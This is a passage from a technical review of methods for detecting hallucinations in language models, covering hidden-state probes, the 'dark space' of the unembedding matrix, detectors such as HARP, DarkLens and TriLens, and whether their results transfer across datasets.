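Entropy didn't help here, while the probes did very well on two of the three models. But the probe beat output confidence in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For PaliGemma, confidence scored 0.892 on general questions about images, compared with 0.795 for the probe, and 0.859 on questions about text in images, compared with 0.806.

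A probe on yes-or-no questions can also use the model's answer, which entropy ignores because it is the same for a 90 per cent "Yes" and a 90 per cent "No". Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, asked LLaVA-1.5 7B 9,000 POPE questions, half of them about absent objects. Their counts imply that the model wrongly said "Yes" 257 times and wrongly said "No" 1,047 times. About 20 per cent of its "No" answers were wrong, compared with 7 per cent of its "Yes" answers. A detector that flagged every "No" as wrong would have an AUROC of 0.63.

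Bendre and colleagues also report a hidden-state probe that detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.970 at layer 12. They trained and tested the probe only on questions about absent objects, where the correct answer is always "No" and any "Yes" is a hallucination, so the probe is predicting the model's answer. The projection does this even better at the last layer, where the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits matched the model's recorded answer on at least 8,998 of the 9,000 questions. The probe's result shows that the answer is largely settled by layer 12, but it doesn't show that the hidden state contains an error signal that the projection misses.

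Another of their results comes closer to testing for such a signal. They trained a second probe to predict whether the object was really in the image, then applied it to the questions the model had answered "Yes". The probe's score separated the 257 wrong answers from the 3,453 right ones with an AUROC of about 0.89. So the hidden states often contained evidence that the object was absent even though the model said it was present. Some of this separation could still reflect low confidence, if the probe also gives lower scores when the model only narrowly favors "Yes" over "No". The paper doesn't give the AUROC of the model's own yes–no margin on the same answers, which would show how much the probe adds.

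The paper shows that one vocabulary-space score misses evidence in the hidden states. Contrastive decoding runs the model again with a degraded input and uses the difference between the two sets of logits to correct the answer. When the degraded input was a noisy image, the shift in the yes–no margin separated wrong from right "Yes" answers with an AUROC of only 0.523. The hidden states in the degraded run still encoded whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.777, so subtracting one run's logits from the other's cancelled much of the useful information.

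How much a projection shows about an image also depends on how many logits a detector keeps. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object, then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. Probes on just the "Yes" and "No" logits mainly recovered things that could change the answer, such as noise in the image.

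With more of the top logits, the probes could also recover details such as a sphere's material when the question mentioned only its colour, and to some degree facts about other objects. The yes–no margin can therefore lose information just because it uses only two logits, even when the unembedding matrix carries that information into others. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested for properties of the image, not for whether the answer was correct, but their results suggest that a classifier on a few hundred named logits could detect visual errors that entropy and confidence miss.

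## Does the missing signal lie in directions the vocabulary barely registers?

Hidden-state probes can detect errors that entropy and confidence miss, possibly because the sign of an error lies in the dark space, the hidden-state directions that the unembedding matrix scales down most. A signal there would hardly change any logit, so tracking the answer's probability through the layers wouldn't reveal it. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* reports that, across five models and 12 datasets, the tuned lens gave largely similar probability curves for the final token whether the model was certain or uncertain, which is a reason to look beyond those curves.

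To separate the dark part of a hidden state from the rest, take the singular vectors of W_U with the smallest singular values, usually the last 5 per cent, and place them as columns in a matrix V_dark. Then

P = V_dark V_darkᵀ

h = Ph + (I − P)h

where Ph is the dark part and (I − P)h the visible part. Researchers have linked the dark part to attention, confidence, reasoning and the use of a supplied text. Only some of these functions would help to detect a false answer.

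### Where attention goes when it has nothing to fetch

Cancedda, who defined the dark space in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, suspected that models might use it to carry information over long distances without disturbing the prediction of the next word. He tested this on Llama 2 models by removing selected directions from the hidden states and measuring the loss on 405 English prompts. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the dark part of one early feed-forward block's output raised the loss sharply, so that part was clearly not noise.

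The explanation involves the first token, a special marker that is the same in every prompt. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads put their surplus attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The early feed-forward block writes a very long, almost completely dark vector at that position, and the vector stays there until the last few layers. Because the vector is dark, heads can attend to it with little effect on the next-token prediction.

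Cancedda then exchanged the filtered parts of hidden states between prompts instead of deleting them. This left the first token's state unchanged, because that state doesn't depend on the prompt, but it disturbed the states at all later positions. Leaving the dark directions unfiltered now gave no special benefit. When he filtered only the first token, the benefit returned. He concluded that the dark space mainly supports the attention sink. As long as he preserved the sink, removing a quarter of the other directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

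This is good evidence about ordinary text, but an average loss can hide a function that matters for only a few tokens, such as copying a name from a passage. Cancedda also found some later tokens that received a lot of attention and had unusually large dark parts from about layer 13. Their states pointed in very different directions from the first token's, and he couldn't tell whether they were additional sinks. A detector should leave out the first token, because its huge dark part contains no information about the answer.

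### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some weakly read directions also affect a model's confidence. In the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues examined a few neurons that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training would probably have shrunk these if they were useless. The neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions with singular values close to zero, probably the same ones that Carlini and colleagues missed because of rounding.

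These "entropy neurons" increase the norm of the hidden state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits. Halving the logits of Paris, London and Rome in the toy example lowers the probability of Paris from 0.952 to 0.79 without changing the ranking of the three tokens.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's scaling factor held constant. This removed a large share of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

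One of these neurons appears to hedge the model's predictions. When GPT-2 Small processed the same 100 tokens twice, it became much more confident the second time. Limiting the neuron's activation on the second pass to its first-pass average reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its normal activity slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes.

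The neurons write into dark directions, but they change the entropy of the last layer's distribution, which is a vocabulary-space feature. A program that projects hidden states onto the vocabulary would therefore miss the effect only if it skipped the normalisation or read an earlier layer. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by changing the logits directly, moving the prediction towards or away from the general frequencies of words.

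*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) follows calibration through all the layers of several open models and describes a calibration direction in the residual stream. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent of them are right. The calibration direction could be dark, visible or a mixture, and measuring its projection onto V_dark would show which. But even perfect calibration wouldn't identify individual errors. A model that gives 100 answers a probability of 0.98 each can get two of them wrong and still be calibrated.

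### HARP's "reasoning" directions

The detector HARP looks for signs of error directly in the dark space. People reason first and then put part of their reasoning into words, and Hu and colleagues propose that a model's last hidden state likewise contains reasoning that never reaches its text. In their theory, directions with positive singular values form a "semantic" subspace, and those with singular values of exactly zero form a "reasoning" subspace.

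Since W_U usually has full column rank, most models have no reasoning subspace at all under this definition. In practice, Hu and colleagues therefore use the bottom 5 per cent of directions instead. They justify this by requiring that the matrix lose little when they remove these directions:

√(Σ σᵢ² over the removed directions) ≪ √(Σ σᵢ² over the kept directions)

This condition is a weak test of whether the removed directions are special. Even if all singular values were equal, removing any 5 per cent of them would give a ratio of √(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.23 between the two sides. With the bottom-band values that Xu measured in ten models, the ratio would be about 0.13 to 0.14.

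Hu and colleagues also checked that the tokens a model chose by greedy decoding kept their top ranks after they removed the dark part, so it rarely decides the next token by itself. The check doesn't show what the dark part contains, because the result could be the same for noise, an attention sink or knowledge that the model didn't use.

The detector projects the last layer's hidden state at each token onto the dark directions and passes the result to a small neural network, which gives the token a score between 0 and 1. The answer's score is its highest token score. In an example about the capital of the United States, "Shanghai" scores 0.73, while every token of the correct answer scores below 0.01. The detector worked best with 256 directions, which is 7.1 per cent of the hidden dimension in Qwen2.5 7B and 6.3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

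For training, the models generated ten answers per question. Hu and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its wording or meaning was close enough to the reference. They trained the detector on 75 per cent of the questions that the model had answered correctly at least once, and tested it on the remaining 25 per cent plus all the questions the model had never answered correctly. Almost every answer to the never-correct questions is an error, so a detector can also score well by recognising unfamiliar subjects.

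The table gives AUROCs for the two datasets on which Hu and colleagues ran control experiments. "No projection" uses the same number of raw hidden-state features, and "random directions" uses singular vectors chosen at random from the full set.

| Model and dataset | HARP | No projection | Random directions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ Open | 0.840 | 0.629 | 0.676 | 0.789 |
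| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ Open | 0.894 | 0.704 | 0.595 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.714 |

HARP also led on TriviaQA, scoring 0.928 with Qwen and 0.929 with Llama, while the best other methods scored 0.853 and 0.763. None of the other methods learned from labelled answers. They included perplexity, measures of agreement between several sampled answers, and HaloScope, which trains on unlabelled answers. HARP's lead may come as much from training on labels as from its choice of directions.

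### What HARP's controls leave open

The control with no projection discards more than 90 per cent of the hidden state's coordinates, so it isn't an ordinary hidden-state probe. Hu and colleagues don't report a detector trained on the full last hidden state, which includes the dark part. Without that result, we can't tell whether isolating the dark part improves detection or only recovers some of the information in the discarded coordinates.

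The control with random directions shows that 256 dark directions are more useful than 256 random ones. However, Xu found that the bottom band holds more than its proportional share of the variance in late layers, and a neural network may learn faster from features that vary a lot, whatever their relation to W_U. A better control would use 256 visible directions with equally high variance. If the dark directions still performed better, their weak effect on the vocabulary would be a more convincing explanation for their usefulness.

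The name "reasoning" implies that the detector reads a chain of reasoning, but good results don't show this when most of the questions ask for short facts. A stronger experiment would use problems with several steps, change one intermediate result, and check whether the dark part changes accordingly. It would then transfer that dark part to another run and check whether the conclusion changes too.

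The paper comes closest to testing this with a single prompt, which asks for the capital of Epsilon, an invented place. The model made up the answer "Kaiyuan". When Hu and colleagues removed 8, 16 or 32 dark directions at layer 1, the model replied vaguely that the capital was probably wherever the government was. When they removed 64, it invented another capital, "Elea". The dark part affected the answer, but this single case doesn't show that it contained reasoning, so "weakly read directions" would be a safer name.

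### Shuffling the dark parts of a text

Kuleshova and colleagues give stronger causal evidence about what the dark space does after the first token in the October 2026 paper that introduces their detector, DarkLens. They leave the first token's state unchanged in every experiment to separate the dark space's other functions from the attention sink.

They began with a copying task. Each input contained 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, and a model normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by looking up the first. The researchers exchanged the dark parts of states at the same position in different sequences, over four consecutive layers:

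ĥ = (visible part of h) + (dark part of another state h′), rescaled to the length of h

In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the exchange started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B was smaller.

Any large disturbance could spoil copying, so they needed a control that did equal general damage. They took directions from the middle of W_U's spectrum and added more until exchanging them raised the loss on Wikipedia text as much as exchanging the dark parts did, to within 0.01. This control left Qwen's copying largely intact.

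They then turned to natural text. NQ-Swap pairs questions with passages in which a wrong answer replaces the right one. One passage names Gyanendra of Nepal, instead of Paul Hogan, as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. ConflictQA also supplies false information. The researchers tested whether the model gave the tokens of the passage's answer a higher average log probability than those of the answer it had produced without the passage. Three other datasets contained yes-or-no questions with no passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan, and the target was the true answer.

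Because natural texts differ in length, the researchers shuffled the dark parts between positions within the same text. They found a new set of middle directions to match the general damage from shuffling. The table shows how often the model preferred the target answer, with shuffling in layers 20 to 23.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: unchanged | Qwen3-8B: middle | Qwen3-8B: dark | Llama 3.1 8B: unchanged | Llama 3.1 8B: middle | Llama 3.1 8B: dark |
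|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Shuffling the dark parts made Qwen stop preferring the passage's answer on most NQ-Swap questions but hardly affected its recall of facts. Shuffling the middle directions had nearly the opposite effect. Qwen's preference for the passage's answer fell steadily as more dark directions were shuffled, to 0.76 with 32 directions, 0.63 with 64, 0.37 with 128 and 0.22 with 205. In Llama, the dark shuffle lowered this preference from 0.83 to 0.65 and changed little else.

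The controls also show that later layers depend heavily on the dark part. To match the general damage from shuffling 205 dark directions in these layers, the researchers had to shuffle 2,648 middle directions in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama. A direction can evidently have little direct effect on the logits and still strongly affect the attention and feed-forward blocks that read it.

The contrast between using a passage and recalling a fact is harder to interpret. The factual questions were much shorter than the passages, so shuffling their positions had less to disrupt, and they asked for "yes" or "no" instead of a name. The control shuffle damaged Qwen's recall on the same short questions, which reduces this concern for Qwen. Neither kind of shuffling affected Llama's recall, so the control doesn't help much there.

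Disrupting the dark part didn't specifically favor the models' stored knowledge either. On NQ-Swap, the answer from memory and an unrelated but plausible answer gained almost the same amount of probability. The models lost information about what the passage supported and shifted toward generally plausible answers.

The researchers also changed the size of the dark part relative to the visible part. Enlarging it made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it made them follow it less. In Llama, the benefit peaked at a small change and then declined. The two-way effect suggested that the relative size of the dark part could measure how much a model relies on a supplied text.

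### The Dark Matter Ratio as a detector

Kuleshova and colleagues call this measure the Dark Matter Ratio (DMR):

DMR_ℓ = ‖P h_ℓ‖ / ‖h_ℓ‖

For example, a state with a dark part of length 4 and a visible part of length 3 has a total length of 5 and a ratio of 0.8. DarkLens subtracts the ratio at one layer ℓ* from the parametric knowledge score (PKS) summed over selected layers:

score = Σ PKS_ℓ − β · DMR_ℓ*

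DarkLens then averages over the response tokens. A high score means the feed-forward blocks changed the projected distribution a lot while the state had only a small dark part. ReDeEP has the same structure but needs attention weights to measure the use of the document, whereas DarkLens needs only the hidden states from one pass through the model.

DarkLens uses labelled answers to choose four settings, though it doesn't train a classifier. The settings are the number of PKS layers, β, the number of dark directions and ℓ*, which for a 32-layer model allow 32 × 20 × 6 × 32 = 122,880 combinations. Kuleshova and colleagues chose among them using 40 per cent of the data, which for one dataset meant roughly 260 to 300 responses per model. They measured the final AUROC on other responses, so the search couldn't directly inflate it.

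The labels record whether a response contains claims that the source text doesn't support. MS MARCO contains questions with retrieved passages, and XSum contains news articles to be summarized in one sentence. The table shows the contributions of PKS and DMR separately.

| Model and dataset | PKS only | DMR only | DarkLens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
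| Llama 2 7B, MS MARCO | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B, MS MARCO | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B, XSum | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B, XSum | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

DMR alone did better than PKS alone in five of the six cases. Combining them improved on the better of the two only for Gemma, and for Llama 3.1 8B, DMR added nothing to PKS. Across the paper's 12 combinations of model and dataset, DarkLens scored between 0.58 and 0.77. It had the highest score in eight, tied in two and lost in two. Six of its eight leads were 0.02 or less, while the standard deviations across five data splits ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. DarkLens needs little compute and performs about as well as the alternatives, except on Gemma, where it has a clear lead.

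The result depends on which directions the ratio uses. For Llama 2 7B on MS MARCO, 64 dark directions gave an AUROC of 0.72, while 64 middle directions gave 0.50 and 64 random ones 0.52. But the dark directions also account for an unusually large share of the state's length. In the last layer, 205 of them make up 58 per cent of it in Llama 3.1 8B and 77 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 22 per cent for 205 typical directions. As with HARP, there is no control using visible directions that make up a similarly large share.

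The ratio is also ambiguous because it falls when the visible part grows. Doubling the visible part in the example from 3 to 6 lowers the ratio from 0.8 to 0.55, although the dark part hasn't changed. A low ratio might mean either that the model is making little use of the passage or that it is preparing a strong prediction. Testing the lengths of the two parts as separate features would help distinguish these explanations.

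Kuleshova and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect DarkLens would measure faithfulness to a text, not factual truth. If a model repeats the altered passage's claim about Gyanendra of Nepal, its answer is faithful and should get a low score, while the correct answer, "Paul Hogan", should get a high one. Without a passage, the model has no text to be faithful to, so the experiments don't show whether the dark space distinguishes true from false answers recalled from memory.

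### Do the last layers discard the signal?

Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that the signal disappears before the projection. In their account, middle layers represent the model's uncertainty about its answer, and the last layers discard it because they don't need it to predict the next token. Their paper, *HALT*, was renamed DRIFT in a later version and is unrelated to the log-probability detector also called HALT.

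Small networks were trained on the hidden states of the question, with GPT-4o judging whether the model's answer was correct. On WebQuestions, a dataset of questions about people, places and other entities, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. The peak was around layer 14 of 32 for Llama 2 7B and layer 28 of 35 for Gemma 3 4B.

Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute the decline to "the projection toward token space". Multiplying by W_U can't be the cause, because it happens only after the last layer. The last hidden state of Qwen2.5 7B still has 3,584 coordinates. Later layers could cancel the signal by adding its opposite, or keep it in a form that is harder for a small network to learn. Belrose and colleagues found that representations often change sharply at the last layer, so the second possibility is plausible.

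The choice of tokens could also cause a decline. At "capital" in "What is the capital of Connecticut?", the last layer's hidden state is used to predict "of", which has little to do with whether the model knows the answer. A network that reads all the question's tokens may therefore find less useful information in the last layer, even if the signal survives at the last token.

HARP's detector reads the last layer and reached 0.928 on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B. The last-layer states clearly contained a strong signal, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of signal by that layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector, using a middle layer and with answer tokens included, reached 0.940 on the same dataset and model. The two studies used different labels and test questions, so the small difference doesn't show which layer is better.

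*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports information that a model fails to express. The model answered each question several times, and a linear probe learned to predict the share of correct answers. The probe's score correlated with that share at 0.80. It separated right from wrong answers by 1.88 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread.

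The vocabulary projection may still contain this information. A model that answers correctly half the time must spread its probability over at least two answers, so its output entropy should reflect some of the same uncertainty. The wording of the model's answer may not express its confidence even though its token probabilities reflect it.

Researchers could test Bhatnagar and colleagues' claim directly by trying to predict a good layer-20 probe's score from the last layer's state at the same token. If a second model could do this on new questions, the later layers must have kept the signal. They could then repeat the prediction three times, using only the dark part of that state, then only the visible part, then a set of visible directions matched to the dark part in number and variance. Success with the dark part alone would support the idea behind HARP. Success with the visible part would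 mean the signal was in the logits and summaries such as entropy had discarded it.

Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method can detect missing knowledge but not systematic errors from false training data or mistakes in reasoning. Vocabulary-space features already detect many cases of missing knowledge through low confidence. The test should therefore compare confident errors with correct answers of the same output entropy. Swapping dark parts between these two groups, as Kuleshova and colleagues did between positions in a text, could then show whether the signal also affects the model's answers.

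## Do the detectors measure truth, and do they carry over to new data?

A detector can reach a higher AUROC by using any cue that correlates with errors in a dataset. Models make more errors on hard questions and obscure subjects. Wrong answers may also be longer than right ones or worded differently, and in some datasets the tested model didn't write them. A detector that relies on such a cue can do well on held-out questions from the same dataset but fail on data where the cue no longer correlates with errors.

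### What the question gives away

Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 20 per cent of the easy ones and 80 per cent of the hard ones wrong. A detector that separated hard questions from easy ones, without using the answers, would have an AUROC of 0.80. It could still be useful for warning people about hard questions, but it would give right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

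Real detectors may get much of their score this way. For Mistral on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues' probe already performed well above chance at the end of the question, before the model had answered. In Cheang and colleagues' data, the subject's popularity alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers fairly well. An unfamiliar name could also raise the entropy at every layer, regardless of what the model then answers.

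Pooling data with different error rates has a similar effect. *Grounding Probes* tests detectors on RAGTruth responses from six models. The share of responses with unsupported content ranges from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4 to 55.8 per cent for Mistral 7B. The best probe scored 0.894 on the pooled responses but averaged 0.857 when each model's responses were scored separately, so some of the pooled score came from differences between the models.

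Response length is another possible cue, because a longer response has more room for an unsupported claim. Ranking the RAGTruth responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. When the researchers compared responses of similar length, the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance. Yang and colleagues don't report a length-only or question-only baseline for TriLens.

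### Answers that the model didn't write

TriLens reads the model's internal states while the model processes a supplied answer. Errors in supplied answers can be much easier to detect than the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model has correct beliefs about 80 of 100 facts and mistaken beliefs about the other 20, and a probe detects perfectly whether the model believes a statement. Researchers supply one true and one false statement about each fact, and none of the false statements matches the model's own mistakes. The probe flags all 100 false statements and 20 of the true ones, for an AUROC of 0.90. If the model then answers questions about the same facts and always states what it believes, the probe flags none of its answers, including the 20 wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.50.

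Yang and colleagues' explanation of why TriLens works relies partly on this kind of conflict. They suggest that uncertainty can rise when the feed-forward blocks retrieve the true token but "the forced context fixes the output on the wrong one". When the model generates its own answer, different blocks can still promote different tokens, but no outside text forces the model to continue from an answer it would not have produced.

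How much this concern applies depends on how each dataset was made. HaluEval has one faithful and one hallucinated response to each of 10,000 questions, according to *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024), and Yang and colleagues use its labels directly. The dataset dates from 2023 and their three models from 2024, so those models can't have written the responses. Because every question has one response of each kind, a detector can't use question difficulty to predict the label, but it could use differences in wording.

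SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, also comes with its own labels. Only some of its questions can be answered from the accompanying passage. If the "hallucinated" examples are the unanswerable questions, a detector could learn to recognise those questions without judging the answers. Yang and colleagues don't say which answers they pair with the unanswerable questions.

Yang and colleagues mention a fixed preprocessing procedure for HotpotQA and TriviaQA but don't explain where the wrong answers come from. They could be the tested models' own answers or supplied ones. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), for example, used Gemma 2 2B to answer TriviaQA questions, kept plausible wrong answers and paired each with the reference answer. A classifier could do well on such data by distinguishing a model's writing style from that of the reference answers. There is no evidence that Yang and colleagues built their data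 this way, but their description doesn't rule it out.

The overall improbability of the supplied text can't explain all of TriLens's success, because perplexity measures it directly and did little better than chance on HaluEval. However, perplexity averages over many tokens, while a classifier given 84 to 126 entropies could learn how a single unexpected word affects the layers. Testing TriLens on the same models' own answers to the same questions would show how much its success depends on using supplied text.

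### Artificial and natural errors

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with hidden-state probes in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They had Llama 2 13B summarise news articles, reply in conversations using a supplied sentence, and describe restaurants from lists of facts. The natural errors were the parts of each response that three annotators marked as unsupported.

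The researchers also used artificial errors. For the news articles, they took human-written summaries that other researchers had edited to introduce mistakes. For the other two tasks, they kept the human-written response and changed the source facts so that the response no longer matched them. The probes read the model's hidden states as it processed these texts under teacher forcing.

The table shows how well probes trained on one kind of error detected each kind. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain errors) and recall (the share of responses with errors that the probe flags). The last column gives the F1 on natural errors when responses are flagged at random, at the rate that maximises F1.

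| Task | Natural to natural | Artificial to natural | Natural to artificial | Artificial to artificial | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on artificial errors was almost perfect at detecting more of them, but no better than random flagging at detecting natural ones. The two training sets were about the same size for this task. The right and wrong artificial examples used the same kind of human-written response, so writing style can't have revealed the errors. The probe seems to have learned a sign of mismatch with the source that the model's own errors often lacked.

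Training on natural errors and testing on synthetic ones worked better for two of the tasks. The exception was news summaries, where CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotation rules for the two kinds of error may have differed. These results concern faithfulness and hidden states, so we can't use them to estimate how much worse TriLens would do on natural errors. But they are a good reason not to treat its score on HaluEval as an estimate of how well it would detect a model's own mistakes.

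### From one question set to another

Yang and colleagues trained TriLens on one dataset and tested it on another. It had the highest AUROC of the three methods on all 12 such pairs.

| Detector | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |

A drop of about 0.06 is small, and TriLens never fell below 0.79. A single classifier trained on all four datasets averaged 0.895, almost as high as separate classifiers. The entropy patterns are therefore not specific to one dataset.

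However, all four datasets contain English questions with mostly short answers, and Yang and colleagues gave each equal numbers of right and wrong examples. If supplied wrong answers produce similar entropy patterns in several datasets, a classifier could use that cue across them without measuring truth. The results may also come from only one of the three models, because ICR Probe's same-dataset average of 0.825 matches its scores for Gemma, whereas its averages for Qwen and Llama were 0.78 and 0.76. Yang and colleagues don't treat the test as evidence of universal generalisation.

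Transfer results in *ICR Probe* (Zhang et al., 2025) depend heavily on the choice of datasets. With Llama 3 8B, a probe trained on HotpotQA scored 0.778 on HaluEval, higher than the 0.760 of a probe trained on HaluEval, but those two datasets differ very little. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.566 on TriviaQA, whose questions come without a passage.

The comparison with ICR Probe also needs some caution. For Gemma, Yang and colleagues' ICR Probe scores match those of Zhang and colleagues to four decimal places on all four datasets, even though one team used SQuAD 2.0 and the other used the original SQuAD. This suggests that Yang and colleagues took the scores from the earlier paper instead of running ICR Probe on the data they used.

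### One boundary for many tasks

A linear probe divides the space of internal vectors with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. In the simplest version, researchers subtract the average vector for wrong answers from the average for right ones:

θ = average(h for right answers) − average(h for wrong answers)

The boundary is then the set of vectors h for which θ · h = 0. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether one such boundary could work for every task.

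A linear probe trained on TruthfulQA alone, using Llama 2 7B, was 82.3 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4 per cent on eight other datasets, where random guessing gives 50. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63.3 per cent. The probe had evidently learned something specific to TruthfulQA.

Training on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task worked better. Liu and colleagues tested these probes on eight datasets from three kinds of task left out of training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completions. The table compares the average accuracy of the simple probe described above with that of two baselines.

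| Model | Probe | Asking the model | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.5% | 64.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.9% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 59.1% | 64.3% |

The variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This supports the idea that many tasks share some signal. It may also explain why CH-Wang and colleagues found little transfer between tasks, since they trained on only one or two at a time. But for Llama 2 13B, the probe was only about one percentage point better than asking the model.

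The wrong answers were again supplied. GPT models wrote many of them, and others came from multiple-choice options or altered facts. A probe could have learned to recognise GPT-written text, but the results suggest this wasn't the main signal. The simple probe for Llama 2 7B was only 58.5 per cent accurate on Natural Questions, where GPT wrote the wrong answers, but averaged 67.9 per cent on the sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong endings. Even so, the study shows a partly shared boundary between right and wrong supplied answers, but doesn't show that it would detect a model's own errors.

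The probes also used the outputs of selected attention heads, without projecting them onto the vocabulary. It is an open question whether a classifier trained on ranks and entropies would benefit as much from varied training data.

### Statements under rewording

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions are also evidence about text supplied to the model. They separate true statements from false ones, which helps show that a model represents whether a statement agrees with what it has learned. This doesn't show that the model represents its own answer as false when it makes a mistake.

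In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of separation survives changes in wording. They altered statements by adding typos, negating them, changing the word order or translating them into French or Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so a poor score couldn't come from a probe that had learned the old wording. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was.

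With Llama 3.1 8B, linear and nonlinear probes on the hidden states and an output-based score all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original true and false statements, but all three declined as the text became less familiar. The output-based score is the probability of the token for "true" relative to the one for "false", so it is a vocabulary-space feature of the last layer. In this test, it declined faster than the probes, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the nonlinear one.

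The nonlinear probe's decline also appeared on exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge representations are shallow and tied to familiar wording. Some of the decline may instead occur because heavy typos make a statement hard to understand, which would lower a detector's score even if the model's knowledge of the fact were robust. The cause matters less in practice, since real users also make typos and phrase questions in unusual ways.

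### Reading another model's answers

If a detector relied on a signal of fabrication found only in the model that wrote the answer, it would need that model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (October 2026) tests a detector that uses a second model, the observer, which reads the source text, the question and the finished response without generating anything. A linear probe classifies the average of the observer's hidden states over the response.

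The four observer models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers left one of the six response-writing models out of the training data, along with the prompts used for testing, AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average. They estimated that a new response-writing model would probably lower it by no more than about 0.02. Asking the observers directly whether a response was supported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73, though the researchers tried just one prompt.

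CH-Wang and colleagues had similarly found that Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters could detect errors in the 13-billion-parameter model's responses about as well as that model could. For faithfulness errors, then, much of the signal is available to any capable model that reads the response alongside its source. TriLens's test on HaluEval was in effect also an observer test, because its models read answers they hadn't written.

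Question difficulty explains little of the RAGTruth result. Probes that read the observer's hidden state just before the response scored about 0.52, whereas probes that averaged it over the response scored 0.73 to 0.80 under the same conditions. One reason is that RAGTruth contains responses from all six models to every prompt, so the same prompt can have both supported and unsupported responses.

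Changing the dataset had a larger effect than changing the model that wrote the responses. The RAGTruth probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogues, but it does have summaries, and the same probes scored 0.77 to 0.84 on those. A probe that does well on a task in one dataset may therefore do worse on the same task in another.

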